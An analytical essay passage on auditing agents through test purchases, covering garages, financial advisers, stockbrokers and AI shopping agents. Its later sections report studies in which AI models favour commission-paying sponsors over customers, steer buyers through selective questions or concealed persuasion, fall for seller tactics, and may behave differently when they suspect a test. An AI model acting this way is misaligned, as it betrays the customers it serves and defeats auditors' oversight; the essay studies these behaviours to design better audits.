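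Suppose the bakery's owner approves an order for 5,000 boxes of a given size for no more than $2,500. If the agent buys the wrong size, she should get her money back. If it pays $2,100 when $1,900 was possible, it has followed her instruction and she has no claim. Adding "get the best price" to her instruction wouldn't help, because the terms give "best" as an example of an intention that American Express may be unable to verify. The cover also doesn't seem to include money that a thief takes from her bank account, since that isn't a charge on the card.

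An agent booked a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos for Sebastian Heyneman, which would be a harder case. If he had set a $1,000 budget, the charge would have gone against his instruction, but without a budget it arguably did not. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which made the agent, told CBS News that shopping was not yet a good use for such systems and that his company didn't recommend it.

On 13 October American Express published a method for recording a customer's instruction before an agent pays, so that the card issuer can check the purchase against it. No company was using the method yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). American Express also said that it had not seen a rise in disputes over purchases by agents, as Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) reports, but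 this is another clean record based on few purchases.

### When a guarantee is a signal

A guarantee repays customers after a loss, and it can also help them identify a careful provider beforehand. Suppose a careful provider's agent causes one $50,000 theft in 100,000 deals and a careless provider's causes one in 10,000. Promising to repay every theft costs the careful provider an average of 50 cents a deal and the careless one $5. If customers will pay $2 more per deal for an agent with the guarantee, the careful provider gains $1.50 a deal by offering it, while the careless one would lose $3. Only the careful provider offers it, so customers can trust its agent without having seen a failure. This works for any extra fee between 50 cents and $5. Above $5, both providers offer the guarantee, so customers can't use it to tell them apart.

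The provider must also bear the cost itself and be able to pay. A start-up with $1 million can promise to repay any number of thefts, because it would go bankrupt after the twentieth and pay nothing for the rest. American Express's cover is little help in judging which agent is safest, because American Express pays and offers the same terms for every registered agent. The cover would be more informative if the company charged careless providers more or removed them from its register.

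Guarantees against bad deals are less useful because customers rarely discover those deals. Suppose a provider promises to refund the $200 that a customer loses on a bad deal. If customers discovered every bad deal, then at the earlier failure rates of 5% and 40%, the promise would cost $10 per deal for a provider that bargains properly and $80 for one that doesn't. If customers discover only one bad deal in twenty, those costs fall to 50 cents and $4. A provider that skips the bargaining could then afford the guarantee if offering it let the provider charge $5 more per deal, and might advertise it prominently.

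A refund, however, gives the owner a reason to check. If she can get one, spending half an hour phoning two other suppliers after the boxes have arrived could be worth $200, whereas otherwise the calls would only tell her what she lost. Every customer who makes such calls also raises the share of bad deals that comes to light.

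## Test purchases from human agents

Few customers will check their agent's work after every order, but researchers and consumer groups can do it for thousands of them. In an audit study, or test purchase, they pose as customers and compare the service with a known standard. That standard stands in for the deal a customer could have had otherwise, which ordinary customers never see. Audit studies have covered mechanics, financial advisers and stockbrokers.

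### How testers get the missing comparison

A tester can bring in a problem she already knows how to solve, as Kerschbamer and colleagues did when they took laptops to repair shops.

Testers have no correct price to look up, so they give the same order to several agents at the same moment. If six agents order the same 5,000 boxes on the same morning and one pays $1,900, a customer whose agent paid $2,100 has good reason to think that agent could have paid less.

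Matching orders in this way also saves purchases. With unrelated purchases and prices that vary by $15, a tester needed 617 from each agent to detect a gap of $2.50. When two agents buy the same item at the same time, whatever makes that item expensive that day affects both prices. If *r* is the correlation between the two prices, the number of pairs the tester needs is:

2 × (1 − r) × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (15 ÷ 2.50)²

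That is 617 pairs if the prices are unrelated, 309 if *r* is 0.5 and 62 if *r* is 0.9.

When testers can't send identical orders at once, they randomly choose which business gets which visit and when. Otherwise they might always visit the expensive garages on busy Mondays and mistake a tired mechanic's errors for dishonesty. Random assignment also lets them change one line of the script and measure the effect. *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) describes two such experiments by Balafoutas and colleagues, who took taxis in Athens. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the route. Passengers who mentioned that an employer would reimburse them were about 13% more likely to pay too much.

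The expert must not know that the visit is a test. Ideally, the tester also doesn't know what result the researchers expect, because a tester who looks sceptical might get different service. Someone independent should set the benchmark before the first visit, or the researchers may be tempted to adjust it to fit what they find.

Test purchases deceive people who haven't agreed to take part and use up their working time. Paying the normal price and visiting each business only once limits the harm. Some faults used in the tests, such as a headlight that points at the ground, also endanger other people. Secretly recording a conversation is illegal in some places, and a tester who invents an income on a loan application may be committing fraud.

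Naming a business based on one visit can also mislead, because a garage that pads one bill in twenty has a 95% chance of passing, and an honest garage may make a mistake that day. Small audits are therefore much better at measuring a whole trade than at judging one firm in it.

### A Subaru with a loose battery cable

The economist Henry Schneider ran his garage visits as a graduate student. According to *When Trust in an Expert Is Unwise* (Leonhardt, 2007), he drove his father's old Subaru to Montreal, where mechanics from the Automobile Protection Association, a Canadian consumer group, inspected the whole car. They found a small hole in the exhaust pipe, a blown taillight and several other minor problems, which gave Schneider a list of what the car needed.

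Before each visit he loosened the battery cable and drained some of the coolant. He told every garage, from a memorised script, that the car had failed to start a few times, and he asked for a thorough inspection. These are the results from 40 garages, as reported in *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012):

| What the garage did | Garages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Told him about the loose battery cable | 27 | 68% |
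| Told him about the low coolant, which can ruin an engine | 11 | 28% |
| Recommended costly repairs that the car plainly didn't need | 10 | 25% |

Schneider thought that only 20% of the garages deserved a passing grade, according to Pew Research Center's *Expert Opinions* (2007).

A driver would have noticed if the mechanic had missed the cable problem, because the car would have failed to start again. She wouldn't have noticed a missed coolant problem until the engine overheated, perhaps months later, and she would never have learned that the new starter motor was unnecessary. The visits can't fully separate disloyalty from incompetence, because a mechanic who recommends a new battery may want the money or may have misread the symptoms.

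The result also depends on what the tester counts as cheating. *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (Schneider, 2012) covers 51 garage visits. Only three garages billed for work they hadn't done, by an average of $32, which according to Rasch and Waibel came to 2% of total charges. An auditor who only compared bills with the work done would have judged almost all the garages honest and missed both the unnecessary repairs and the neglected coolant.

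Schneider then tested whether the hope of future business improved the service. In matched pairs of visits, the tester posed either as a one-time customer or as someone who might come back. The prospect of repeat business didn't significantly improve the service, though it did affect the diagnosis fee. Garages with more free capacity were more likely to recommend a repair.

This fits the earlier calculation of when the fear of losing customers deters cheating. A driver whose car starts will probably return whether or not the mechanic checked the coolant, so checking it earns the garage nothing. But a real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. If the prospect of repeat business cut needless recommendations from 25% of visits to 10%, a researcher comparing separate groups would need about 97 visits of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting even that large a drop. The garages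 may also have doubted that a stranger would really come back.

### Five faults in every car

The German automobile club ADAC has run garage tests on a bigger scale. Club members volunteer cars of similar age that are due for a regular inspection. The club's experts then create the same five faults in each car: a dead licence-plate lamp, a soft spare tyre, a loose exhaust, low coolant and a badly aimed headlight. All five are on the manufacturers' checklists. Each garage gets one car, and the club accepts whatever repairs the garage recommends.

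Rasch and Waibel used the tests from 2006 and from 2008 to 2010. They limited their analysis to 134 incorporated garages, because only those have to publish their finances. On average, the garages found 4.2 of the five faults. Six garages (4.5%) charged for repairs they had not made. Cheating may have been more common than this, because the club's data don't show whether a garage charged too much for repairs it did make.

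To find what distinguished the six, the researchers counted each garage's competitors within ten kilometres, since nearby rivals make it easier to get a second opinion. They also measured each garage's distance to the nearest motorway. The club tows broken-down cars to the closest garage, so a garage near a motorway serves more drivers it will never see again.

| Characteristic | The 6 that overcharged | The 128 that didn't | Estimated effect on the chance of overcharging |
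|---|---|---|---|
| More competitors than the median garage | 17% | 52% | 7.8 points lower |
| Debts larger than assets | 50% | 12% | 11.4 points higher |
| Average number of faults found | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 points lower per extra fault |
| Within 1,500 metres of a motorway | 50% | 27% | 7.7 points higher |

These estimates match the theory of reputation quite well. A garage has little future business to protect if it is close to bankruptcy or its customers are passing through. But more competition doesn't always reduce fraud. Rasch and Waibel cite a study of vehicle emissions tests by Bennett and colleagues, who found more fraud where competition was stronger, because drivers wanted the inspector to cheat.

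The evidence for the effect of reputation is thin. Three of the 38 garages near a motorway overcharged (7.9%), compared with three of the other 96 (3.1%). If one fewer motorway garage had overcharged, the first figure would have been 5.3%. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23) until the researchers controlled for the garages' other characteristics. The reputation effect lost its significance again when they added 25 garages from one chain and left out finances, which didn't vary within the chain.

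Schneider's design isolates the effect of repeat business better than Rasch and Waibel's, because he changed what each garage believed about its customer, while they compared garages that differed in location and perhaps in many other ways. Neither study gives customers much reason to rely on repeat business.

### Advisers and their clients' portfolios

Financial advice is harder to check than a car repair, because nobody can work out the correct investments by inspecting the client. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) therefore sent trained auditors to financial advisers and varied the portfolios they presented as their own. Some portfolios reflected chasing funds with high recent returns, which suits advisers because it generates fees. Others ran against the advisers' interests, such as a portfolio of very low-fee index funds or one weighted towards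 a single company's shares.

This design helps separate loyalty from competence. A confused adviser should make mistakes in both directions, sometimes losing money himself, while a disloyal one should correct the client's errors only when that earns him money. Mullainathan and colleagues found that advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced the ones that earned the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

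The harm from such advice is large and hard to see. Suppose a client has $100,000 in a fund that charges 0.1% a year, and an adviser moves it to one that charges 1.1%. If both earn 6% a year before fees, the client will have about $54,000 less after 20 years. Her statements will still show the balance rising in most years.

The pattern doesn't prove that the advisers knew they were giving bad advice. An adviser who sincerely believes that active managers beat the market would recommend the same funds, and the client would lose the same amount. A firm that pays by commission may also attract advisers who believe this. Schoar has also said that honest advisers can struggle to compete when clients are poorly informed, because less scrupulous rivals can attract those clients with exaggerated claims.

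### The same share order at five brokers

Stockbrokers are the closest human parallel to an AI agent that makes deals. The customer tells the broker what to buy, the broker decides where to send the order, and the customer sees the resulting price but not the price another broker would have gotten.

At any moment a share has two quoted prices, say $10.10 for buyers and $10.00 for sellers, and the gap between them is the spread. Most American brokers send small customers' orders to wholesalers, trading firms that usually fill them at slightly better prices than the quotes. Some wholesalers pay brokers for the orders, a practice called payment for order flow. Since late 2019 most of these brokers have charged no commission, so the price the wholesaler gives is the main cost of a trade.

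For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) placed 85,000 market orders, which execute at once at the best price available, through six accounts at five brokers. The average cost of buying and then selling a share ranged from 0.07% to 0.46% of its value, excluding commissions. The researchers sent the same order to every account at the same time, so market movements couldn't explain the differences. An investor who bought and sold $10,000 of shares 50 times in a year would have lost $350 through the cheapest account and $2,300 through the most expensive.

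The wholesalers caused the gap by systematically giving different brokers different prices for the same trade. Payment for order flow didn't explain it. The account that charged commissions and took no such payments got some of the worst prices in the sample, so an investor who assumed that a broker without these payments would be the most loyal, and therefore the cheapest, would have chosen badly.

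The researchers later bought fractions of shares at some of the same brokers. They measured cost as a percentage of the spread, where 0% means the customer traded at the midpoint and 100% means she paid the full quoted price. Fidelity's customers paid less than Robinhood's on whole shares (28% against 46%) but more on fractions (72% against 13%). A customer who tests agents with one kind of order can therefore choose the wrong one for another kind.

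### Brokers who kept paying more

Brokers can compare the wholesalers they use, so we might expect them to move orders to the cheapest ones. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Minding the Store?*, tested this with about 150,000 trades worth $22.4 million between December 2021 and May 2023. The researchers chose shares and times at random, placed matching orders at several brokers with their own money, and sold within 30 minutes.

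For each broker, the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive wholesaler was 42% to 151% of the broker's average cost. The gaps persisted, so past costs predicted future ones. Yet about two-thirds of the brokers sent each wholesaler a nearly fixed percentage of their orders, and the more expensive wholesalers tended to get more. The remaining brokers chose wholesalers share by share and responded to past prices.

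In a simulation, Huang and colleagues sent every order to the wholesaler that had been cheapest the month before. This cut costs by 34% on average. The savings were 33% to 60% at the brokers that used fixed slices and 8% to 14% at the others. Real savings might be smaller, because wholesalers could change their prices once brokers began to switch.

The brokers have a legal duty to seek the best execution for their customers. An earlier draft of *Who Is Minding the Store?* (2024) explains that they must review the quality of their trades at least every three months and either change an arrangement that gives worse results or justify keeping it. But investors bear the full cost of a bad price, so a broker gains little directly by getting a better one. The broker, though it is the investor's agent, also can't fully compare prices, because it doesn't see what the same wholesaler gave another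 broker for the same order.

Huang and colleagues explain the results with a model in which brokers find it costly to move their business. A wholesaler with a large share of a broker's orders can then raise its prices without losing many of those orders. When a new wholesaler, Jane Street, began to compete for Robinhood's orders in early 2022, the existing wholesalers cut trading costs on those orders by 14% on average. Robinhood was the most responsive broker in the sample, so the threat of losing its business was believable.

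Another possible explanation is that the test orders were tiny, worth about $100 or a single share, and brokers may pay more attention to large ones. Ernst and colleagues studied data from three anonymous brokers and found that they did respond to wholesalers' prices, but those brokers had volunteered their data and may have been better than most. The brokers that switched wholesalers readily also had higher costs overall, perhaps because their customers' orders were riskier for wholesalers to fill.

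### What publication changed

ADAC publishes each garage's results in its magazine and online. Rasch and Waibel's analysis pools single visits to different garages, so it can't show whether garages improved after publication. A garage that learned which five faults ADAC plants could look for those and neglect other faults.

The best-known evidence that published grades change conduct comes from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that inspection scores then rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Their later work found that chain restaurants were cleaner than independent ones, which Rasch and Waibel attribute to the chains' reputations.

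The finding about illness is now in doubt, because Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) showed that better data didn't support it. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and illness then fell just as much in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The rise in scores is separate evidence, but inspectors may have marked more leniently once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. Grades probably affect how restaurants behave during inspections, but it is less clear that they make the food safer.

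Rule 605 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long required wholesalers and exchanges to publish statistics on the prices they give for share trades. The rule didn't cover brokers, so investors couldn't use the reports to choose one. It also excluded orders of fewer than 100 shares, which make up about 60% of orders and close to 20% of trading volume. In 2024 the SEC adopted a wider version that covers larger retail brokers and small orders, but it still doesn't require separate figures for each pair of broker and wholesaler.

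Combined figures can mislead. In the invented example in the table, where costs are again a percentage of the spread, wholesaler A is cheaper than wholesaler B for both brokers. But one broker's customers often know where the price is heading, so their orders cost more to fill, and that broker supplies 80% of A's orders and only 20% of B's.

| Orders | Wholesaler A | Wholesaler B |
|---|---|---|
| From the broker with easy orders | 20% | 30% |
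| From the broker with difficult orders | 50% | 60% |
| All orders combined | 44% | 36% |

Someone who read only the bottom row would send orders to the more expensive wholesaler. Huang and colleagues found this problem in real data, where cheaper wholesalers attracted more of the difficult orders and an earlier study based on the public reports had concluded that the largest wholesalers were the cheapest. Test purchases avoid this problem because every agent gets the same order.

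Firms can also optimize for published averages. Huang and colleagues chose random trades partly because wholesalers might give their best prices on the narrow set of orders that brokers use to judge them.

Few investors are likely to read reports on trades that cost them a few dollars each. Brokers are more likely to read them, since the reports show how their prices compare with their rivals'. A broker near the bottom could use the figures to press its wholesalers for better prices, which would benefit its customers even if they never read the reports.

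## Test purchases from AI agents

An auditor can test an AI agent more cheaply and precisely than she can test a mechanic or a stockbroker. She can send an identically worded order to several agents at the same moment. She can also repeat it many times, because an agent that keeps no memory between sessions won't recognise her. All of an agent's customers use much the same software, so a few hundred orders can show what service a million people get, at least until the provider changes it, while a visit to one garage is evidence only about that garage.

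### An audit step by step

Suppose a bakers' trade association wants to compare buying agents. It could work like this:

1. It collects orders that its members really placed last month, draws a random sample and writes down how it will score the results.
2. It fixes the customer's limits. For each order, every agent gets the same description of the bakery, the same specification and delivery date, and the same price ceiling.
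3. It runs the agents in parallel against the same suppliers, from separate accounts and in random order, so that no agent always gets a supplier's last cheap pallet.
4. It records the full delivered price, checks that the goods match the specification, and measures the gap between each price and the lowest that any agent reached.
5. It repeats the test after each announced update, and every few months in case there was a silent one.

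The customer's wording can greatly change the result. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), models picked sponsored options 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. Alavi and Nozari (2026) also argue, in *When Agents Shop for You*, that sellers can infer how much a customer would pay from the way her agent describes her. The association should therefore use several realistic customer descriptions across the sample, but give all the agents the same description for any single order.

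Updates can also overturn earlier findings. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured products in the bottom row of a shopping page, while the official release favoured the top row.

The gap in step four understates the customer's loss if all the agents bargain weakly, because the lowest price that any of them reached may still be higher than the supplier's limit. Luck has the opposite effect, because it widens the gap even when the agents are equally good. If prices vary by $15 and results on the same order have a correlation of 0.8, six equally good agents would pay, on average, about $8.50 more than the luckiest of the six. The association should rank agents by their average prices and not by this gap alone. It could learn the true limit by using simulated suppliers whose costs it sets itself, as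 Liang and Xu did, but real suppliers may bargain differently.

The association can ask each agent for a binding quote and let the baker accept the cheapest, so it doesn't have to buy everything twice. This costs almost nothing in goods and gives a supplier a real sale, but it misses any fees or extras that an agent accepts at checkout.

### What pairing saves

An unpaired test needs 617 purchases from each agent to detect a gap of $2.50 when prices vary by $15. If two agents' prices for the same item have a correlation of 0.8, the formula for matched orders gives:

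2 × (1 − 0.8) × (1.645 + 1.282)² × (15 ÷ 2.50)² ≈ 123 pairs

Pairing cuts the number of purchases from 1,234 to 246 because it reduces the standard deviation of the difference between two prices from about $21 to about $9.50. This assumes a correlation of 0.8 between paired prices, and the association would have to estimate the real figure from its first few dozen orders. If it were 0.6, the test would need 247 pairs, or 494 purchases.

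Testing more agents takes more orders per agent, because there are more pairs to compare. Among six agents, there are 30 possible claims that one pays less than another. To keep the chance of publishing any false claim below 5%, the association would need about 256 rounds, or 1,536 quotes.

### Loyalty tests by commission

An AI agent may accept a price that is $200 too high because it bargains badly or because its provider earns a commission. To tell these causes apart, an auditor keeps the customer, goods and prices the same and changes only whether the provider earns something from the sale. If the agent's choices then change, incompetence can't explain the difference.

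Suppose a provider takes commissions from any shop that joins its partner scheme. The auditor opens two shops that sell identical boxes at the same price, and enrols one of them. Halfway through, she swaps their roles in case the agent prefers one shop's name. Over the whole test, a loyal agent should buy from the paying shop about half the time. If it does so 65% of the time, she needs about 92 orders for a 90% chance of detecting the bias. She can then raise the paying shop's price gradually until the agent switches shops. The price difference at that point shows how much of the customer's money the agent will give up for the provider's commission. This method can't reveal a private contract between the provider and a large supplier.

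Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, ran a simpler test on 23 models. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and the model's instructions encouraged it to favour those airlines. It had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%.

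Wu and colleagues also varied the commission (1%, 10% or 20%) and the customer's wealth. The models responded more consistently to the customer's circumstances than to the size of the commission. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who didn't. An audit that used only one kind of customer could therefore miss the customers an agent serves worst.

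The experiment by Wu and colleagues measures how readily a model goes along with a provider that asks it to favour sponsors. It isn't evidence that any company steers its customers, as the travel blog View from the Wing points out in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*. The post also objects that the models only followed their instructions, but that doesn't explain all the results. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only for the customer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in most versions of the test, in many cases over 90% of the time. A model's obedience also wouldn't excuse a provider that told it to favour sponsors. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), secret instructions that conflict with the customer's can breach the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on agents.

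In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) compared sales messages written by a language model with plain factual descriptions. The model acted as a travel company's assistant and wrote a message to sell a holiday on which the company earned commission. A second model, playing the traveller, read either this message or the factual description and decided whether to accept the holiday. Over 143 paired comparisons, the sales message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points (p = 0.003), or 11 more bookings. With another model as the traveller, the rise was 3.5 points, which wasn't significant until Liu extended the test to 270 pairs.

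Liu's test has two weaknesses as a measure of loyalty. It used small models and chose cases where the traveller was nearly undecided, so the effect is probably larger than in ordinary bookings. It also compared a sales message with a bare description, so some of the effect may come from enthusiasm the assistant would have shown without a commission. A cleaner test would compare two messages from the same assistant, one written with a commission at stake and one without.

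### Sponsored at random

Assigning sponsorship at random also lets testers measure steering in the many purchases that have no correct answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue and secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". If the sponsorship had no influence, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and anything above that measures the steering.

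| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detected which books were promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who noticed no bias have a detection score of zero. Chatbot users were more satisfied than people who searched, so star ratings would have been higher for the interface that steered people most. Outside tests can find this kind of influence even when the people affected are unable to detect it.

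A loyalty test has to cover the whole conversation, because an agent can steer a customer before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes how an agent could do this through its questions. If the supplier that pays commission is also the fastest, the agent can ask the bakery's owner how soon she needs the boxes and never ask about her budget. It can then recommend that supplier based on her truthful answer. The auditor should also check what the agent did, not just what it reported. In an example from *AgentDecept* (2026), a customer asks an agent to move everything rated below 4.2 out of her shopping cart. The cart contains a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0, so the auditor can check afterwards whether the umbrella is still there.

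Some AI products already come in versions with and without a commercial stake. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that when OpenAI introduced advertising in February 2026, ChatGPT users could avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer daily messages on the free one. An auditor could compare the free plan with and without ads. The paid plans are less suitable for comparison because they may offer more capable models. Comparing companies, such as Google and Anthropic, is harder still because their products differ in many ways besides advertising. Google shows ads in its AI search summaries, while Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of them, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

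### Sellers' tactics

An agent can also serve someone else's interest because a seller outwits it. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and wrote requests for which exactly one product was best. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version with eight common sales tactics, such as sponsored placement, costs that appear late and low-stock warnings. The tactics promoted a random set of products other than the best one, and the goods and prices were the same in both versions.

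Models from five families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral marketplaces and 17.3% of the time in the others. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On the general shopping site, sponsored placement alone cut its success from 100% to 63.3%. Li and colleagues then moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the page. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in every run and bought it 48 times.

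These choices benefited the marketplace and its favoured sellers. The agents were not disloyal, since nobody had told them to favour anyone, but the provider still has some control over the outcome. On the shopping site with all the tactics switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time at the low setting and 90.0% at the high one, so a provider that quietly lowered the setting to save computing would leave its customers much more exposed to sellers. Even the high setting wasn't enough for a catalogue of 2,112 products. The model found the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with the tactics, stopping each time on the first of 88 pages. It succeeded 80% of the time with software that made it settle the customer's aims before browsing and check its decision before buying.

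These marketplaces used all eight tactics at once and always promoted the wrong products, which a real shop may not do. Allouah and colleagues ran milder experiments, in which AI agents saw eight products on a page with randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels. The table shows how often each model would choose a product that it otherwise chose 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
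|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models were slightly less likely to choose products labeled "sponsored", but sellers usually pay for position, which had a much larger effect. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top increased its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced this effect.

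Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agent. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features, its market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, though most individual rewrites had no significant effect. In tests with skincare products, Chu and Hou (*Incumbent Advantage*, 2026) found that authoritative marketing language, including invented clinical evidence, was worth up to 0.17 extra stars.

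Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or independent evaluators publish each model's habits, such as its preference for certain positions, instead of a single ranking. Sellers could use this information to target the agents, but they can already get it by running their own tests.

### Providers that recognise a test

A provider that can spot test orders could bargain properly for the auditor and skip the work for everyone else. Recognising even 40% of the test orders would make a real gap of $2.50 look like $1.50, and the association would need 343 pairs to detect it instead of 123.

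Researchers who check for substituted models face the same problem. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, point out that some earlier tests relied on special sets of questions, which a dishonest seller could recognize and pass to the genuine model. Their test asks the seller 100 different questions from real ChatGPT conversations, each only once. The auditor also runs each question 100 times on her own copy of the claimed model. She scores every answer, including the seller's, by how unexpected its words are, and notes where the seller's answer ranks among hers. The ranks spread evenly from lowest to highest if the models are the same, so if they bunch together, the seller is probably using a different model.

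Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's detection rate over every share of answers that a cheating seller might replace, from none to all. The average was 64% for a heavily compressed copy of one Llama model but only 13% for a lightly compressed copy. It was 86% to 90% for hidden instructions that removed a model's safety limits. Like API-TAIL, the test works only for open models, and the researchers haven't tried it against a seller that knows the method.

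Auditors can disguise an audit of buying agents in the same way. If 123 members each place one order from their normal accounts, in their own words, a provider sees 123 bakeries buying boxes, whereas a new account that places 123 orders in a week would be easy to spot. Nobody repeats an order with the same provider, because the two orders in each pair go to different companies.

The model may also react to a suspected test, even if its provider does nothing to encourage this. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that models adapt their political answers to what they infer about the person asking. Agents in the bargaining games described earlier also became tougher when the user was present. Ordinary-looking orders reduce this risk, but an auditor can't rule it out from the agent's replies alone. She can compare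 her results with a sample of real customers' past orders. If those customers paid much more for similar goods, the agent may be behaving differently in the test.

### Contracts, suppliers and conflicts of interest

A provider's terms of service may forbid automated accounts, false identities or published comparisons. Some database companies have long barred customers from publishing performance tests without permission. An audit by real bakers ordering goods they need would not require false identities, but a ban on publishing could still stop it. Legislators could make such bans unenforceable for good-faith tests, and regulators could demand access regardless of the terms.

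A supplier that gets six similar requests in an hour may guess that someone is comparing agents and quote them all the same price, which would hide the differences between the agents. To reduce this risk, the association can spread each order over more suppliers and stagger the pairs through the day. But the longer the delay within a pair, the more prices can move and the less pairing helps.

An auditor also has a reason to be lenient if the provider pays for the audit and can choose another auditor next year. Garages have passed cars at inspection to keep drivers as customers, and Moody's gave generous ratings to the complex products it was paid to rate. The conflict would be smaller if providers paid into a common fund and someone else picked the auditor at random. Publishing the raw prices would also let others check the ranking.

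### Who would pay

Suppose an audit of two agents costs $20,000, half of all bakeries use each agent, and the worse one costs its users $2.50 more per purchase. A bakery that makes 100 purchases a year would save $250 a year by switching from the worse agent to the better one. Before the audit it doesn't know which it has, so the results are worth about $125 a year to it. No bakery would pay $20,000 for that, but 160 such bakeries together would recover the cost in a year. Each would prefer to let the others pay and read the results for free.

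Publishers can spread the cost of test purchases over many readers and reach people who would never join an association. But readers can pass the results on without paying, and some review sites earn commissions on the products they recommend. If providers paid a publisher that ranks them, the publisher would also need to be tested for loyalty to its readers.

Regulators can pay for test purchases from taxes or a levy on providers, and they can inspect system prompts and commission contracts that outsiders never see. But they may move slowly, and they would have to decide what to measure. Liu finds that rules in several jurisdictions forbid manipulating customers without explaining how to test for it.

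A buyers' group knows which orders matter to its members and can place them from ordinary accounts. It could keep the results private so that non-members can't benefit for free, but this would also limit the pressure on providers. For buying agents, the most practical arrangement is probably for a buyers' group to run the test with public money and publish the prices, while a regulator examines the contracts.

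### What publication does to the provider's incentive

Publishing the results of test purchases raises the observation rate, because customers learn about deals they could not judge themselves. Suppose the bakery and every other customer discover none of their own bad deals, so any provider would profit by skipping the bargaining. An auditor tests each agent once a year, in a quarter the provider can't predict. Her report has a 90% chance of exposing a provider that skips the bargaining and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one.

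With the earlier $10 fee, $2 saving and δ of 0.976, honesty is then more profitable than skipping the work if at least about 3% of customers would leave after a bad report. In any quarter, skipping the work raises the provider's chance of losing a given customer by about 0.6 percentage points (25% × (90% − 5%) × 3%), just enough to outweigh the $2 saving. In the earlier example, customers who discovered 1.8% of failures themselves produced the same increase, because skipping the work made 35 more deals in every 100 fail, and 1.8% of 35% is also about 0.6%. Most customers don't need to read the report, because the few who read it protect the rest, as long as the provider can't tell who those few are and treat only them well.

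The deterrent covers only the kinds of order that the auditor samples, so she has to test custom-printed boxes as well as standard ones.
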